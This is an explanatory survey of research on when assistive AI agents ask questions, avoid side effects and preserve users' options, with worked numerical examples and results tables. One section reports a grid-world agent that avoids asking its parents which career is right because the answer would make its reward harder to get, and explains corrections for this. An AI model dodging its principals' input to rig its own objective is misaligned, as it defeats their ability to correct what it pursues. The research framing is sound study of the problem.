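Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, study a robot that can ask questions while it works. They train it on many versions of a task, each with a different reward function, so that it can estimate how well each action would turn out under each reward function. When the robot is working for someone, it tracks how likely each reward function is to match that person's preferences. At every step, it calculates how valuable it would be to know which of two possible actions the person prefers. If the value of the best comparison exceeds a threshold, the robot asks about it.

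Suppose a passenger prefers either the left or the right lane, with equal probability. Driving in her preferred lane has a value of 10 to her, and driving in the other has a value of 6. If both lanes are open, knowing her preference raises the expected value from 8 to 10. If lorries block the right lane, the car has to stay in the left lane whatever she prefers, so knowing her preference doesn't raise the expected value. With a threshold of 1 for this gain, the car waits to ask until the right lane clears. If the car instead asked whenever it was uncertain about the value of its best action, it would ask in both situations.

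In a driving simulation, the robot asked fewer questions and scored higher than both a robot that asked at random and one that asked when it was uncertain. Myers and colleagues also report that participants in a user study preferred its questions and its performance.

To save computation, the robot looks only one question ahead, which makes it too pessimistic. But it values an action by averaging the results it would get if it knew the true reward function from then on, which can make it too optimistic. Suppose one road leads to a fork where the exit the passenger prefers is worth 10 to her and the other is worth nothing. A second road is worth 8 whatever she prefers. The robot values the first road at 10 because it assumes it will know which exit she prefers. If it has to guess at the fork, the first road is worth only 5 on average, less than the second.

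Myers and colleagues argue that these errors may cancel out, because the robot will probably ask when it reaches the fork, and they found that the approximation worked well in their experiments. However, their model assumes that the person answers instantly. If there is less than a 60% chance that the passenger will be awake to answer at the fork, the robot should take the other road even if there is no penalty for asking. Myers and colleagues also set the threshold to get the number of questions they want, so it does not measure how much an interruption bothers anyone.

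An assistant can instead advise the user and leave the action to her. If the kitchen robot suggests beans and she reaches for the sausages, it learns something before the wrong ingredient goes into the pot. But it has to work out why she ignored the advice. She may dislike beans, or she may be using sausages out of habit and would enjoy beans more if she tried them. If the assistant doesn't know her biases in advance, it needs a belief over them as well as over her preferences, which makes planning harder still.

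### When to ask early

Suppose a question matters with probability p, its answer is worth v if it does, and asking reduces the payoff by k. Asking at the start is worth pv − k on average. If the user is certain to be available later, waiting to ask until the question matters is worth p(v − k) on average, which is (1 − p)k more. If she is available only with probability a, waiting is worth ap(v − k).

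With v = 3 and k = 0.5, a question that has an even chance of mattering is worth 1 if the agent asks it early and 1.25a if it waits, where a is the chance that the person will be available later. The agent should therefore wait if a is above 80%. If the question has a 90% chance of mattering, the threshold rises to about 98%. If it has only a 10% chance, asking early is worse than not asking at all, so the agent should wait even if she will probably be away.

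The penalty for asking can also change with time. In the stew example, the robot has to choose between phoning her at work, with a penalty of 2, and asking her at home, with a penalty of 0.5. It should phone if there is less than a 40% chance that she will get home in time to answer.

Waiting can also mean more interruptions. Suppose each interruption puts a burden of 2 on the user and each question adds 0.1. If the robot is already talking to her, asking about soft carrots adds 0.1. If it waits, it will need to interrupt her only if the carrots are soft. With a one-in-ten chance of that, the average burden is 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.21. The robot should therefore ask now, although the answer will probably not matter.

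An assistant needs to ask any questions that bear on an irreversible step before it takes that step. The robot can put off asking how spicy she wants the stew until it is about to add the chilli. It can add more later but can't take any out, so a wrong guess could spoil the dinner. In the Minecraft game, a wrong block takes only one action to remove, so building on a reasonable guess is often better than waiting.

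### An agent that expects to gain by not asking

An agent may also avoid a question because the answer would make its goal harder to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a simulated agent that has to choose a career. The agent moves around a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money is worth 10 if the agent should be a banker, and the stethoscope is worth 1 if it should be a doctor. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from its reward. The agent can walk to either parent and ask which career is right, and the first answer settles its reward function. If it asks neither, its reward function is an equal mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions.

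Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. If it asks its father, who is closer, and then fetches the stethoscope, it takes three turns and earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it asks nobody, half of its reward function is still the banker's, so going straight to the money has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The agent therefore avoids both parents and takes the money, but it earns −0.1 under the correct reward function, which is the doctor's.

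The problem is how the agent learns its reward function. It knows what its parents would say, but its learning rule doesn't use this knowledge unless it asks them. An agent that revised its probabilities correctly would already be certain that it should be a doctor. Good's theorem, that free information never hurts on average, applies only to agents that revise their probabilities correctly, so it doesn't apply here. This agent expects to lose 4.2 by asking, although the walk to its father reduces its reward by only 0.2. If an agent expects to lose more by asking than the effort of getting the answer can explain, and asking would not close off any options, its designer should suspect the learning rule.

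Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the average reward function it expects to end up with. Here, asking leads to the doctor's reward function and not asking leads to the mixture. In an unriggable process, the following average is the same for every policy π:

Σₕ P(h | π) × (expected reward function after history h)

A history is everything the agent does and observes in one run, and P(h | π) is the probability of history h under policy π. The condition must also hold from any point partway through a run.

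An agent can still learn the wrong reward function from an unriggable process. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, and the mother's answer is the correct one. The agent has an even chance of learning each reward function whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But the agent asks its father because he is closer. It expects to earn 5.2 but actually earns 2.45 on average. It would have earned 5.0 by asking its mother.

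Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stronger property, which they call uninfluenceability. Facts about the world determine the reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. To give a learning process this property, the designer chooses a default policy, such as going straight to the mother. The agent's reward function is then whatever the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy:

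P(R | world) = Σₕ P(h | default policy, world) × P(R | h)

P(R | h) is the probability that the original learning process assigns to reward function R after history h. Nothing the agent does now can change what its mother would have said under the default policy. When both parents would say "doctor", the corrected agent already knows this, so it goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Neither agent asks anyone, but the corrected one acts on the answer it would have received.

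The correction also prevents pointless questions. An uncorrected agent that knows its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor" still walks to its mother to make sure it ends up with the banker's reward function. It earns 9.5, while the corrected agent goes straight to the money and earns 9.9.

A basic assistance game already has the stronger property, because nothing the agent does changes the person's reward function, and her answers are only evidence about it. The kitchen robot can't make beans more valuable to her by avoiding the question. The property no longer holds if a designer defines the goal as whatever the user last approved, because the agent could then gain by choosing when to ask and how to phrase the question.

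The counterfactual correction can be hard to apply outside a grid. The designer has to define in advance what counts as asking and whom the agent should ask, and the agent has to predict what the answer would have been. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious limitation for an assistant whose user wants to correct how it learns.

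## What the agent does about preferences it has not learned

Even if an agent chooses and times its questions well, it has to act without knowing most of its user's preferences, so it needs a default for the ones it hasn't learned. It can assume she is indifferent to anything it hasn't learned about, avoid every change she hasn't explicitly permitted, or try to keep her options open so that she can get what she wants herself.

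### Assuming indifference

An agent acts as if people are indifferent to anything its reward function leaves out. If a robot loses a point for each second it takes to reach a light switch but nothing for getting mud on the carpet, it will drive across the carpet with muddy wheels to save one second. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) says that negative side effects occur when an agent optimises an objective that covers only certain aspects of its environment and this has undesirable effects on other aspects.

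A belief over rewards doesn't prevent this by itself. If the robot thinks the user is equally likely to like or dislike a muddy carpet, and just as strongly either way, the average reward for mud is zero, and a risk-neutral robot that cannot ask will drive across the carpet. Such a belief is rarely justified in a home, where most things are the way they are because somebody wanted them that way.

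Indifference is still a reasonable default for some changes. Suppose crossing the carpet saves 50 seconds, but the mud would mean 20 minutes of cleaning if the user minds it. Crossing is then better on average if the chance that she minds is below about 4%. But the robot needs a trustworthy estimate of that chance, and it may have none for a preference it has never asked about.

### Locking everything unknown

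Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, start from a much stricter default and use questions to relax it. They describe each state of the world by a list of features, such as the robot's location, the position of each box and whether each door is open. The agent sorts these features into three groups:

- Free features, which it knows it may change, such as its own location.
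- Locked features, which it knows it must never change, such as the position of a priceless vase.
- Unknown features, about which the user has told it nothing.

The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier proposal by Dario Amodei and colleagues to penalise all side effects. With a finite penalty, a robot would still break a vase if that saved enough time.

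The best policy that changes no locked or unknown feature is called safely optimal. In terms of the visit frequencies f(s, a), the agent maximises the return Σ r(s, a) × f(s, a), subject to the rule

f(s, a) = 0 for every action a in every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value

Further constraints keep the frequencies consistent with the dynamics. The result is a linear program, which standard software can solve unless the MDP is very large.

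### Finding the permissions that matter

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user sends a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. A carpet, three boxes and three doors are between the robot and the switch, and the robot doesn't know which of them it may change. A policy that is best under some pattern of permissions is called a dominating policy, and an unknown feature is relevant if some dominating policy would change it. Dominating policies correspond to the plausibly optimal policies of reward learning, except that the uncertainty is about permissions rather than rewards.

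The robot could find the relevant features by planning for every pattern of permissions, but seven unknown features have 128 patterns. The algorithm DomPolicies instead builds a list of relevant features gradually. It first plans as though nothing were locked. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list. The algorithm then locks the carpet and plans again, which adds box 1 and door 2. It continues to lock combinations of the listed features until it has covered them all and no new features appear. The table shows every plan it has to compute. The times and the long detour that changes nothing are invented for illustration.

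| Features assumed locked | Best route | Unknown features it changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 s |
| Carpet | Move box 1, open door 2 | Box 1, door 2 | 14 s |
| Carpet, box 1 | Move box 2, open door 2 | Box 2, door 2 | 16 s |
| Carpet, door 2 | Long detour | None | 60 s |
| Carpet, box 1, box 2 | Around the boxes, open door 2 | Door 2 | 30 s |

The four relevant features have 16 combinations, and the algorithm skips 11 of them because an earlier plan already gives the answer. For example, the best route with nothing locked changes only the carpet, so it is still the best route when only door 2 is locked.

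Box 3 and door 3 never appear in the last two columns of anyone's plan, so the robot never has to ask about them. It also doesn't have to ask about door 1, which is already open. Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every dominating policy. If box 3 turns out to be locked, the best route found without considering it is still permitted, because that route doesn't move box 3. It is also still the best route, because an extra lock only removes routes. In the worst case, the number of plans still doubles with each additional relevant feature.

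Both routes that move a box go through door 2, so if the user says door 2 must stay shut, the robot no longer needs to ask about boxes.

### Choosing one question about several features

A user may tolerate only one interruption, so Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask a single question about at most k features, such as "Is it okay if I move box 1 or box 2?" The user answers separately for each feature. The robot then follows the best route that changes only features she has just permitted it to change or that it already knew were free to change.

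The robot chooses its question by minimax regret, meaning that it picks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here compares two questions rather than two policies. A question's regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking about k other features, given the permissions the user actually has in mind.

The calculation is simpler than this definition suggests. An adversary who wants to maximise the regret picks a dominating policy that changes at most k unknown features and permits exactly those features. The robot then needs to compare that policy only with the best one available to it after asking its own question. With k = 2 and the times above, three of the six possible questions give these results:

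| Features in the question | Permissions that cause the most regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door 2 | Box 1 and door 2 | 30 − 14 = 16 s |
| Carpet and box 1 | Box 1 and door 2 | 60 − 14 = 46 s |
| Box 1 and door 2 | Carpet only | 60 − 10 = 50 s |

The robot should ask about the carpet and door 2. It might then have to walk around a box it could have moved, but it won't take the long detour when a much faster route is permitted.

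The algorithm MMRQ-k finds this question without evaluating all six. If it starts with box 1 and door 2, the adversary's reply uses the carpet, so it adds the carpet to its pool of features and evaluates the other two pairs from the pool. The adversary's replies to those pairs use only box 1 and door 2, which are already in the pool. Zhang and colleagues prove that the search can stop at this point, without ever adding box 2. The algorithm also rules out questions that cannot be better than one already evaluated. Asking about box 1 and door 2 leaves a regret of 50 seconds when only the carpet is free, so any other question that omits the carpet must leave a regret of at least 50 seconds.

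### How well the selected questions worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, in 1,500 simulated trials. The robot could move north, east or northeast. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while every other cell had a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot could benefit from permission to cross the carpets. They kept carpets out of the left column and the top row so that the robot always had a safe path. It could ask one question before setting off.

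They scored each question on a scale where 0 is the lowest achievable maximum regret and 1 is the regret from a useless question. MMRQ-k matched a brute-force search in every case and was much faster for larger k. The main alternative was a greedy heuristic called Chain of Adversaries, which adds features to the question a few at a time according to the adversary's next best reply. It was faster than MMRQ-k and often found the best question when k was small, but did worse for middling values of k. The gap was widest with ten relevant features and k = 4, when there are 210 possible questions. When the robot could ask about nearly every relevant feature, even a random question worked well.

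The greedy heuristic can fail because it commits too early. In one layout with three carpets, the fastest path crosses carpets 1 and 2, so the heuristic picks those to ask about, although asking about carpets 1 and 3 has a lower worst case. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in their slides, where one pair of features leaves a worst-case regret of 10 and another pair leaves 1.

Another experiment gave the robot a probability that each carpet was free and measured average regret. When permission was very unlikely, the choice of question hardly mattered. When it was almost certain, the greedy heuristic did as well as MMRQ-k. At probabilities in between, MMRQ-k did better.

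### Starting without a safe policy

If every route to the switch changes something unknown, a robot that locks unknown features can't begin. Staying where it is would be safe but useless. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) therefore require a safe policy to reach the goal as well. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds such a policy or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user it cannot do the task safely. It needs a probability that each feature is free, and tries to minimise the average number of questions.

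In one example, two routes both change feature 1, and each also changes one other feature, either 2 or 3. Feature 1 might be a door at the start of both routes, and features 2 and 3 a rug on one and a box on the other. The door has a 50% chance of being free to change, and the rug and the box each have a 60% chance. An obvious strategy is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free, which is the rug or the box. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first takes only 1.7, because if the door is not free to change, neither route is safe and the agent can stop asking.

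The robot can find the better order by keeping track of two kinds of progress. It has a safe route once it has found a free feature in every minimal set that would block both routes. Here those sets are the door alone, and the rug together with the box. It has proved that no safe route exists once each route contains a locked feature. One heuristic scores a feature by adding the expected progress on both:

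score = P(free) × share of blocking sets that contain it + P(locked) × share of routes that contain it

The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. The rug and the box each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door.

This score can make the robot ask more questions than it needs to when a safe route is unlikely. If the door has a 90% chance of being free but the rug and the box have only 10% each, the heuristic still starts with the door and needs 2.71 questions on average. A more elaborate heuristic that also considers how likely a safe route is starts with the rug or the box and needs 2.09.

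In simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both heuristics came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. Computing the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than either heuristic took. The more elaborate heuristic was slightly slower than the simple one but came slightly closer to the optimum. It also came closest to the ideal on a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, where the robot had only five seconds to search for routes and had to work with an incomplete list of them.

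### The limits of locking

Both papers assume that the robot already represents every feature that matters. If no feature describes scratches on the floor, the robot can scratch the floor without breaking any rule. So the robot again assumes that people are indifferent to anything its features don't describe.

They also assume that permissions are independent, so when the user says that box 1 is fragile, the robot learns nothing about box 2. Zhang and colleagues reply that if the robot knows all boxes have the same status, it only needs to ask about one. Real permissions can have conditions. A user who worries about her cat might let the robot open an inner door only if it closes the door afterwards, or only while the outer door is shut. Each extra kind of permission adds combinations to plan for, in the worst case as many as there are states. The robot can simplify by always closing doors,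 even where the user wouldn't have minded an open one, which takes more time but cannot break a rule.

In tests with doors that the robot could close again, MMRQ-k asked about door 2 and the carpet, whereas the greedy heuristic asked whether door 2 was locked and whether the robot had to close it again. Closing a door takes only one step, so knowing about the carpet was more useful than knowing whether the door had to be closed.

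Locking can also make a task much slower than the user expects, or block it entirely. Zhang and colleagues answer that the robot can ask about unknown features, going through all of them if necessary, until it finds a safe policy or runs out of questions. But a locked feature stays locked however inconvenient that is. A user who would rather have a muddy carpet than leave the switch on all night cannot express this through a yes-or-no permission.

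The rule is also hard to apply where accidents can happen. If every route has a one-in-a-million chance of nudging a box, no route is strictly safe. For such cases, the 2020 paper suggests limiting how often the robot may enter unsafe states. The rule also assumes that nobody else changes anything, because it compares each state with the starting state. If the user moves a locked box, the robot is in a forbidden state even though it didn't move the box.

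Finding the best question exactly is impractical in large problems, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an approximate search does not endanger the user. The robot may ask a less helpful question, but it still acts only on the permissions it has received. However, the policy it carries out must meet the constraints, and the approximate planning methods that large problems require may not guarantee this.

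### Keeping the user's options open

An assistant can also help without working out what the user wants. If a box blocks a doorway, moving it lets her go through, whether or not she plans to. Empowerment quantifies this idea by measuring, in bits of information, how much a person's actions influence what happens next.

Suppose a person at a junction with four exits is equally likely to try any of them. If all four are clear, her choice determines which of four places she reaches, so she has 2 bits of empowerment. If boxes block two exits, and trying either leaves her where she is, she has only 1.5 bits, so an assistant that maximises her empowerment moves the boxes.

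The original definition assumes that she uses her actions in whatever way would give her the most influence. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use what they call effective empowerment, which depends on how she actually behaves:

effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γ^t × I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is her action at step t, s⁺ is a state at a random later time, and I is mutual information, which is how much knowing her action helps to predict that later state. This measure avoids crediting the assistant for options she would never use. But if she ignores the north exit only because it has always been blocked, the assistant gets no credit for clearing it until her habits change.

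The quantity is estimated by training neural networks to predict which future states are likely, both with and without the person's action as an input. The assistant earns a reward when including her action improves the prediction. It needs to observe her actions but doesn't need a model of her preferences.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues prove that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, and the person chooses better actions more often, with reliability β, then her average reward is at least (e/β) × √(effective empowerment). The average is over all the goals she might have, so the bound guarantees little about a particular person. The proof also assumes that no state is more likely than any other to be valuable to her, so being able to keep an heirloom in one piece matters no more than being able to move a cardboard box.

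They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The table compares the average reward with that from a method that infers the partner's reward function, an earlier empowerment method and random actions:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random |
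|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens. However, the method that inferred rewards did about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so the comparison does not show that empowerment outperforms a competent model of the partner's preferences. Myers, Ellis and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people.

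### Stopping where the user has a decision to make

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Routine code is easy to predict, so typing it gives her little influence over the program. The assistant should write that part and stop where she has a real choice.

The assistant learns from existing programs. From a random point in each program, a language model computes the probability of the text that follows, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above 2^−η. With η = 0.32, the limit is about 0.8. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3, their combined probability is 0.81 after three pieces and 0.24 after four, so the suggestion ends after the third. The language model is given only the code so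 far, not the problem the programmer is trying to solve.

Predictability is only a proxy for empowerment. A variable's name may be hard to predict but have no effect on what the program does. Conversely, if most programs overwrite an old file without keeping a copy, the assistant may fill in code that does the same for a programmer who wanted a backup.

In tests on 554 programming problems, a language model played the programmer. The programmer solved 17.6% of the problems with a small assistant trained by this method and 7.0% with the best alternative. When a different model played the programmer, it solved 28.2% and 17.0%. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of how much an assistant helps, because in the second test the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to very short suggestions and 32% from the trained assistant, but solved more problems with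 the trained one.

Ellis and colleagues also ran a study with 18 people, who each worked on a problem with the trained assistant and with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens, or short pieces of text, per suggestion:

| Measure | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
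| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

On average, participants accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, yet they preferred the trained one, which did less of the typing. They also rated its suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but with so few people this could easily be chance. These measures do not show whether participants wrote better programs or had more control over them. The version people used could also make much less certain suggestions than the one in the simulations. Its setting of η = 4 let a suggestion continue until its total probability fell to about 6%. Ellis and colleagues tested the method only on competition-style problems and leave ordinary programming to future work.

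### When more options are not what the user wants

People often give up options on purpose, which Myers, Ellis and colleagues name as perhaps the main risk of their approach. Having a young child limits where a family can go on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children. Similarly, a travel assistant that optimized only for flexibility would buy a refundable ticket for someone who is certain of her dates and wants the cheapest fare.

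Empowerment also doesn't measure whether an action has the effect the person intended. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) cites an earlier observation that randomly swapping the keys of an interface leaves the one-step information between commands and results unchanged. At the junction with four clear exits, a wheelchair with its left and right controls swapped would still give its user 2 bits of empowerment.

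*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds that the original measure does not account for people's limited ability to plan, whether they achieve their goals, or how to weigh several people against each other. The paper instead measures a person's power by her ability to bring about any condition she might want, given a model of how she behaves. It also criticises methods that penalise an agent for closing off possibilities, because they count what remains possible for the agent rather than for the person.

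Helping one person can reduce what another can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. Across all 106 layouts, this change lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's.

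## Assistants that ask in ordinary language

The questioning methods described so far need a designer to list the possibilities in advance. Zhang and colleagues' robot starts with a list of boxes, doors and carpets, and Boutilier's agent starts with a list of outcomes. But a user who asks a robot to make her an omelette may want non-dairy milk, or her drink before her food, or something that no designer anticipated. A language model can put any of these preferences into words, write questions about them and interpret her replies. Without a designer's list, the agent has to generate the candidate preferences as well as weigh them, and it can't calculate the value of asking about a preference it hasn't generated.

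### From a vague request to a decision

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the value of information to such requests. Their method, REVOIR, treats a conversation as an assistance game whose hidden parameter is the user's intent, written out in ordinary language. The reward is how well the final result fits that intent, minus costs to the user such as reading questions and writing replies. Planning the whole conversation exactly would be intractable, so REVOIR looks only one step ahead. It needs no extra training. When it answers factual questions, a language model goes through these steps at each turn:

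1. It lists up to five interpretations of the request. The instructions tell it to merge any two that the same answer would satisfy.
2. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each interpretation fits everything the user has said. Each rating divided by the sum of the ratings serves as a probability.
3. It drafts an answer and rates the draft against each interpretation. The weighted average of these ratings, minus any cost, is the value of acting.
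4. It writes five possible questions. For each one, it plays a user who holds each interpretation in turn, writes that user's reply, updates the probabilities, and drafts and rates a new answer. The average result, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
5. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it gives its answer.

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the 1947 film, 0.3 to the 1994 remake and 0.1 to a 1973 television film. Naming only the 1947 actor has an expected value of 0.6. If the agent first asks which version she means, it can always answer correctly, so with a penalty of 0.1 for the question, asking has a value of 0.9. If listing all three actors has a value of 0.8 whichever version she means, because two-thirds of the answer is irrelevant to her, asking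 is still better. With a penalty of 0.25, asking would have a value of only 0.75, and the list would be better.

The instruction to merge interpretations removes some irrelevant preferences before the agent calculates anything. For example, the user may have seen the 1947 film at a cinema or on television, but the same actor played Santa either way, so the agent does not need a separate interpretation for each.

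Good's theorem, that free information never hurts on average, assumes that the agent has the same options before and after the reply. REVOIR writes a new answer each time, and the new one could be worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a condition under which asking still helps. Suppose the agent drafts K answers after the reply and picks the best, all values lie within a range of width D, and each draft has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being within ε of the best possible answer. Asking is then certain to help on average if the expected gain from the information exceeds

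ε + (D − ε) × δ^K

With D = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.24 for one draft and about 0.06 for three. A question worth 0.1 in principle would fall below the threshold with one draft but exceed it with three. To save computation, REVOIR drafts only one answer at a time in its question-answering tests, so it depends on the model writing well whenever the user's meaning is clear.

### Corrections as a substitute for questions

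A user who gets the wrong actor can say "I meant the remake", which tells the agent as much as an answer to a question would have. REVOIR includes this information in the value of acting. Let p be the probability that the first attempt is wrong, c the value lost to a question and its reply, and k the value lost to a correction. If either a reply or a correction is enough to show what the user meant, the value of asking first is 1 − c and the value of acting first is 1 − pk, so the agent should act first if pk is less than c.

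In the film example, p is 0.4. If a correction lowers the value by 0.1, the same as a question, acting first has a value of 0.96 and asking first 0.9. A correction would have to lower it by more than 0.25 before asking became better, because the user has to deal with every question but correct only wrong answers.

This calculation assumes that a wrong attempt does no damage. If it also does the user harm d, the agent should act first only if p(k + d) is less than c. With d = 0.3, p(k + d) is 0.16, so the agent should ask. An assistant that might delete the wrong file should therefore ask more readily than one that might name the wrong actor. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' model allows for a penalty for wrong actions, but their tests with corrections penalized only long messages.

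REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction, here 0.4, as 1 minus the probability of the most likely interpretation. This works for an answer that is either right or wrong. For the list of three actors, the answer's estimated value would be 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.16, although the maximum is 1. Adding the benefit of a correction to an answer that hardly needs one can make the agent too ready to act.

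### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several recorded meanings. One language model simulated the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. The conversation ended after the first answer in one version of the test, while the other version let the user correct the answer up to five times.

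The rivals included an information-gain version of REVOIR, which seeks certainty about what the user means whether or not the answer would improve. Another rival kept asking until entropy fell below a tuned threshold. ReAct, a common way of prompting a model, has it write a short piece of reasoning and then either ask or answer. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, using the tightest limits on message length for REVOIR and its information-gain version:

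| Method | Questions, no corrections | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| Information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Model shown the reference answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0 | 0.619 |

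On this model, REVOIR reduced the number of questions more than it improved answers. ReAct scored slightly higher but asked about twice as many questions when it could not be corrected. REVOIR also processed about four times as much text as ReAct, because it had to simulate all the replies. With two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than ReAct when the first answer was final. With GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain and entropy methods scored about as well as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

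Among the methods using Llama-3.1-8B, only REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct it. Its total of questions and corrections also fell at six of the seven limits on message length, but rose from 1.94 to 2.24 at the tightest limit.

More reasoning did not make models better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. The model asked very few questions above the "low" level, and its scores did not rise steadily with effort. They found similar trends with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer. All three are smaller models in their families, so larger ones may behave differently.

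When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered at once with more than minimal reasoning, it outscored every method that asked questions. Its reply to the Santa question listed the actors from four versions. The scoring rules did not penalise the extra length, so a list that included the intended meaning scored well. Such a list may suit someone using a search engine, but a household robot cannot make several breakfasts and let the user choose.

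### Preferences that matter for one breakfast and not another

The other test used ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent prepares breakfasts in a text simulation of a home with more than 230 objects. Each simulated user has a hidden set of preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the number of preferences satisfied at the end, divided by the number either satisfied or violated. A preference about milk therefore doesn't count if the task involves no milk, and the agent has to work out which preferences matter for each task.

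In the better of two versions, REVOIR gives each candidate preference its own probability. The language model writes a plan, predicts how the kitchen will look afterwards and checks the result against the candidates. With p_m for the probability that the user holds preference m, the expected score is

Σ p_m over satisfied preferences / Σ p_m over satisfied or violated preferences

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user wanting non-dairy milk, 0.3 to wanting drinks first, and 0.5 each to wanting soft eggs and firm eggs. A plan with oat milk, drinks first and soft eggs has an expected score of 1.6 / 2.1, or about 0.76. The score is below 1 only because the plan can't satisfy both egg preferences. If the agent asks how the user likes eggs, it can choose a plan that matches the answer, and the expected score rises to 1. The agent is also unsure about milk and drinks, but asking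 about them would not raise the score, because one plan can satisfy every candidate preference about them.

The version of REVOIR that does worse gives probabilities to six complete profiles instead. The table compares both with other methods, all using Llama-3.1-70B. "Familiar" users are those whose profiles were available for training or as examples:

| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | New users | Questions |
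|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 35.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–2.3 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
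| Planner told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

When given example user profiles, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned method and asked about a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask them all before it started cooking and the other methods could ask at any time. But for familiar users, the examples included the tested user's own profile, so the 56.0% for new users is a better estimate of how REVOIR would do with a stranger.

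The rule for deciding when to ask does not explain the whole gain. Without examples of real profiles, the two versions of REVOIR used the same rule and each asked roughly two questions, but the one with whole profiles did no better than ReAct. Six guessed profiles are unlikely to include the right combination of preferences, whereas separate probabilities for each preference can represent any combination. When the language model saw examples, the whole-profile version improved to about 50%.

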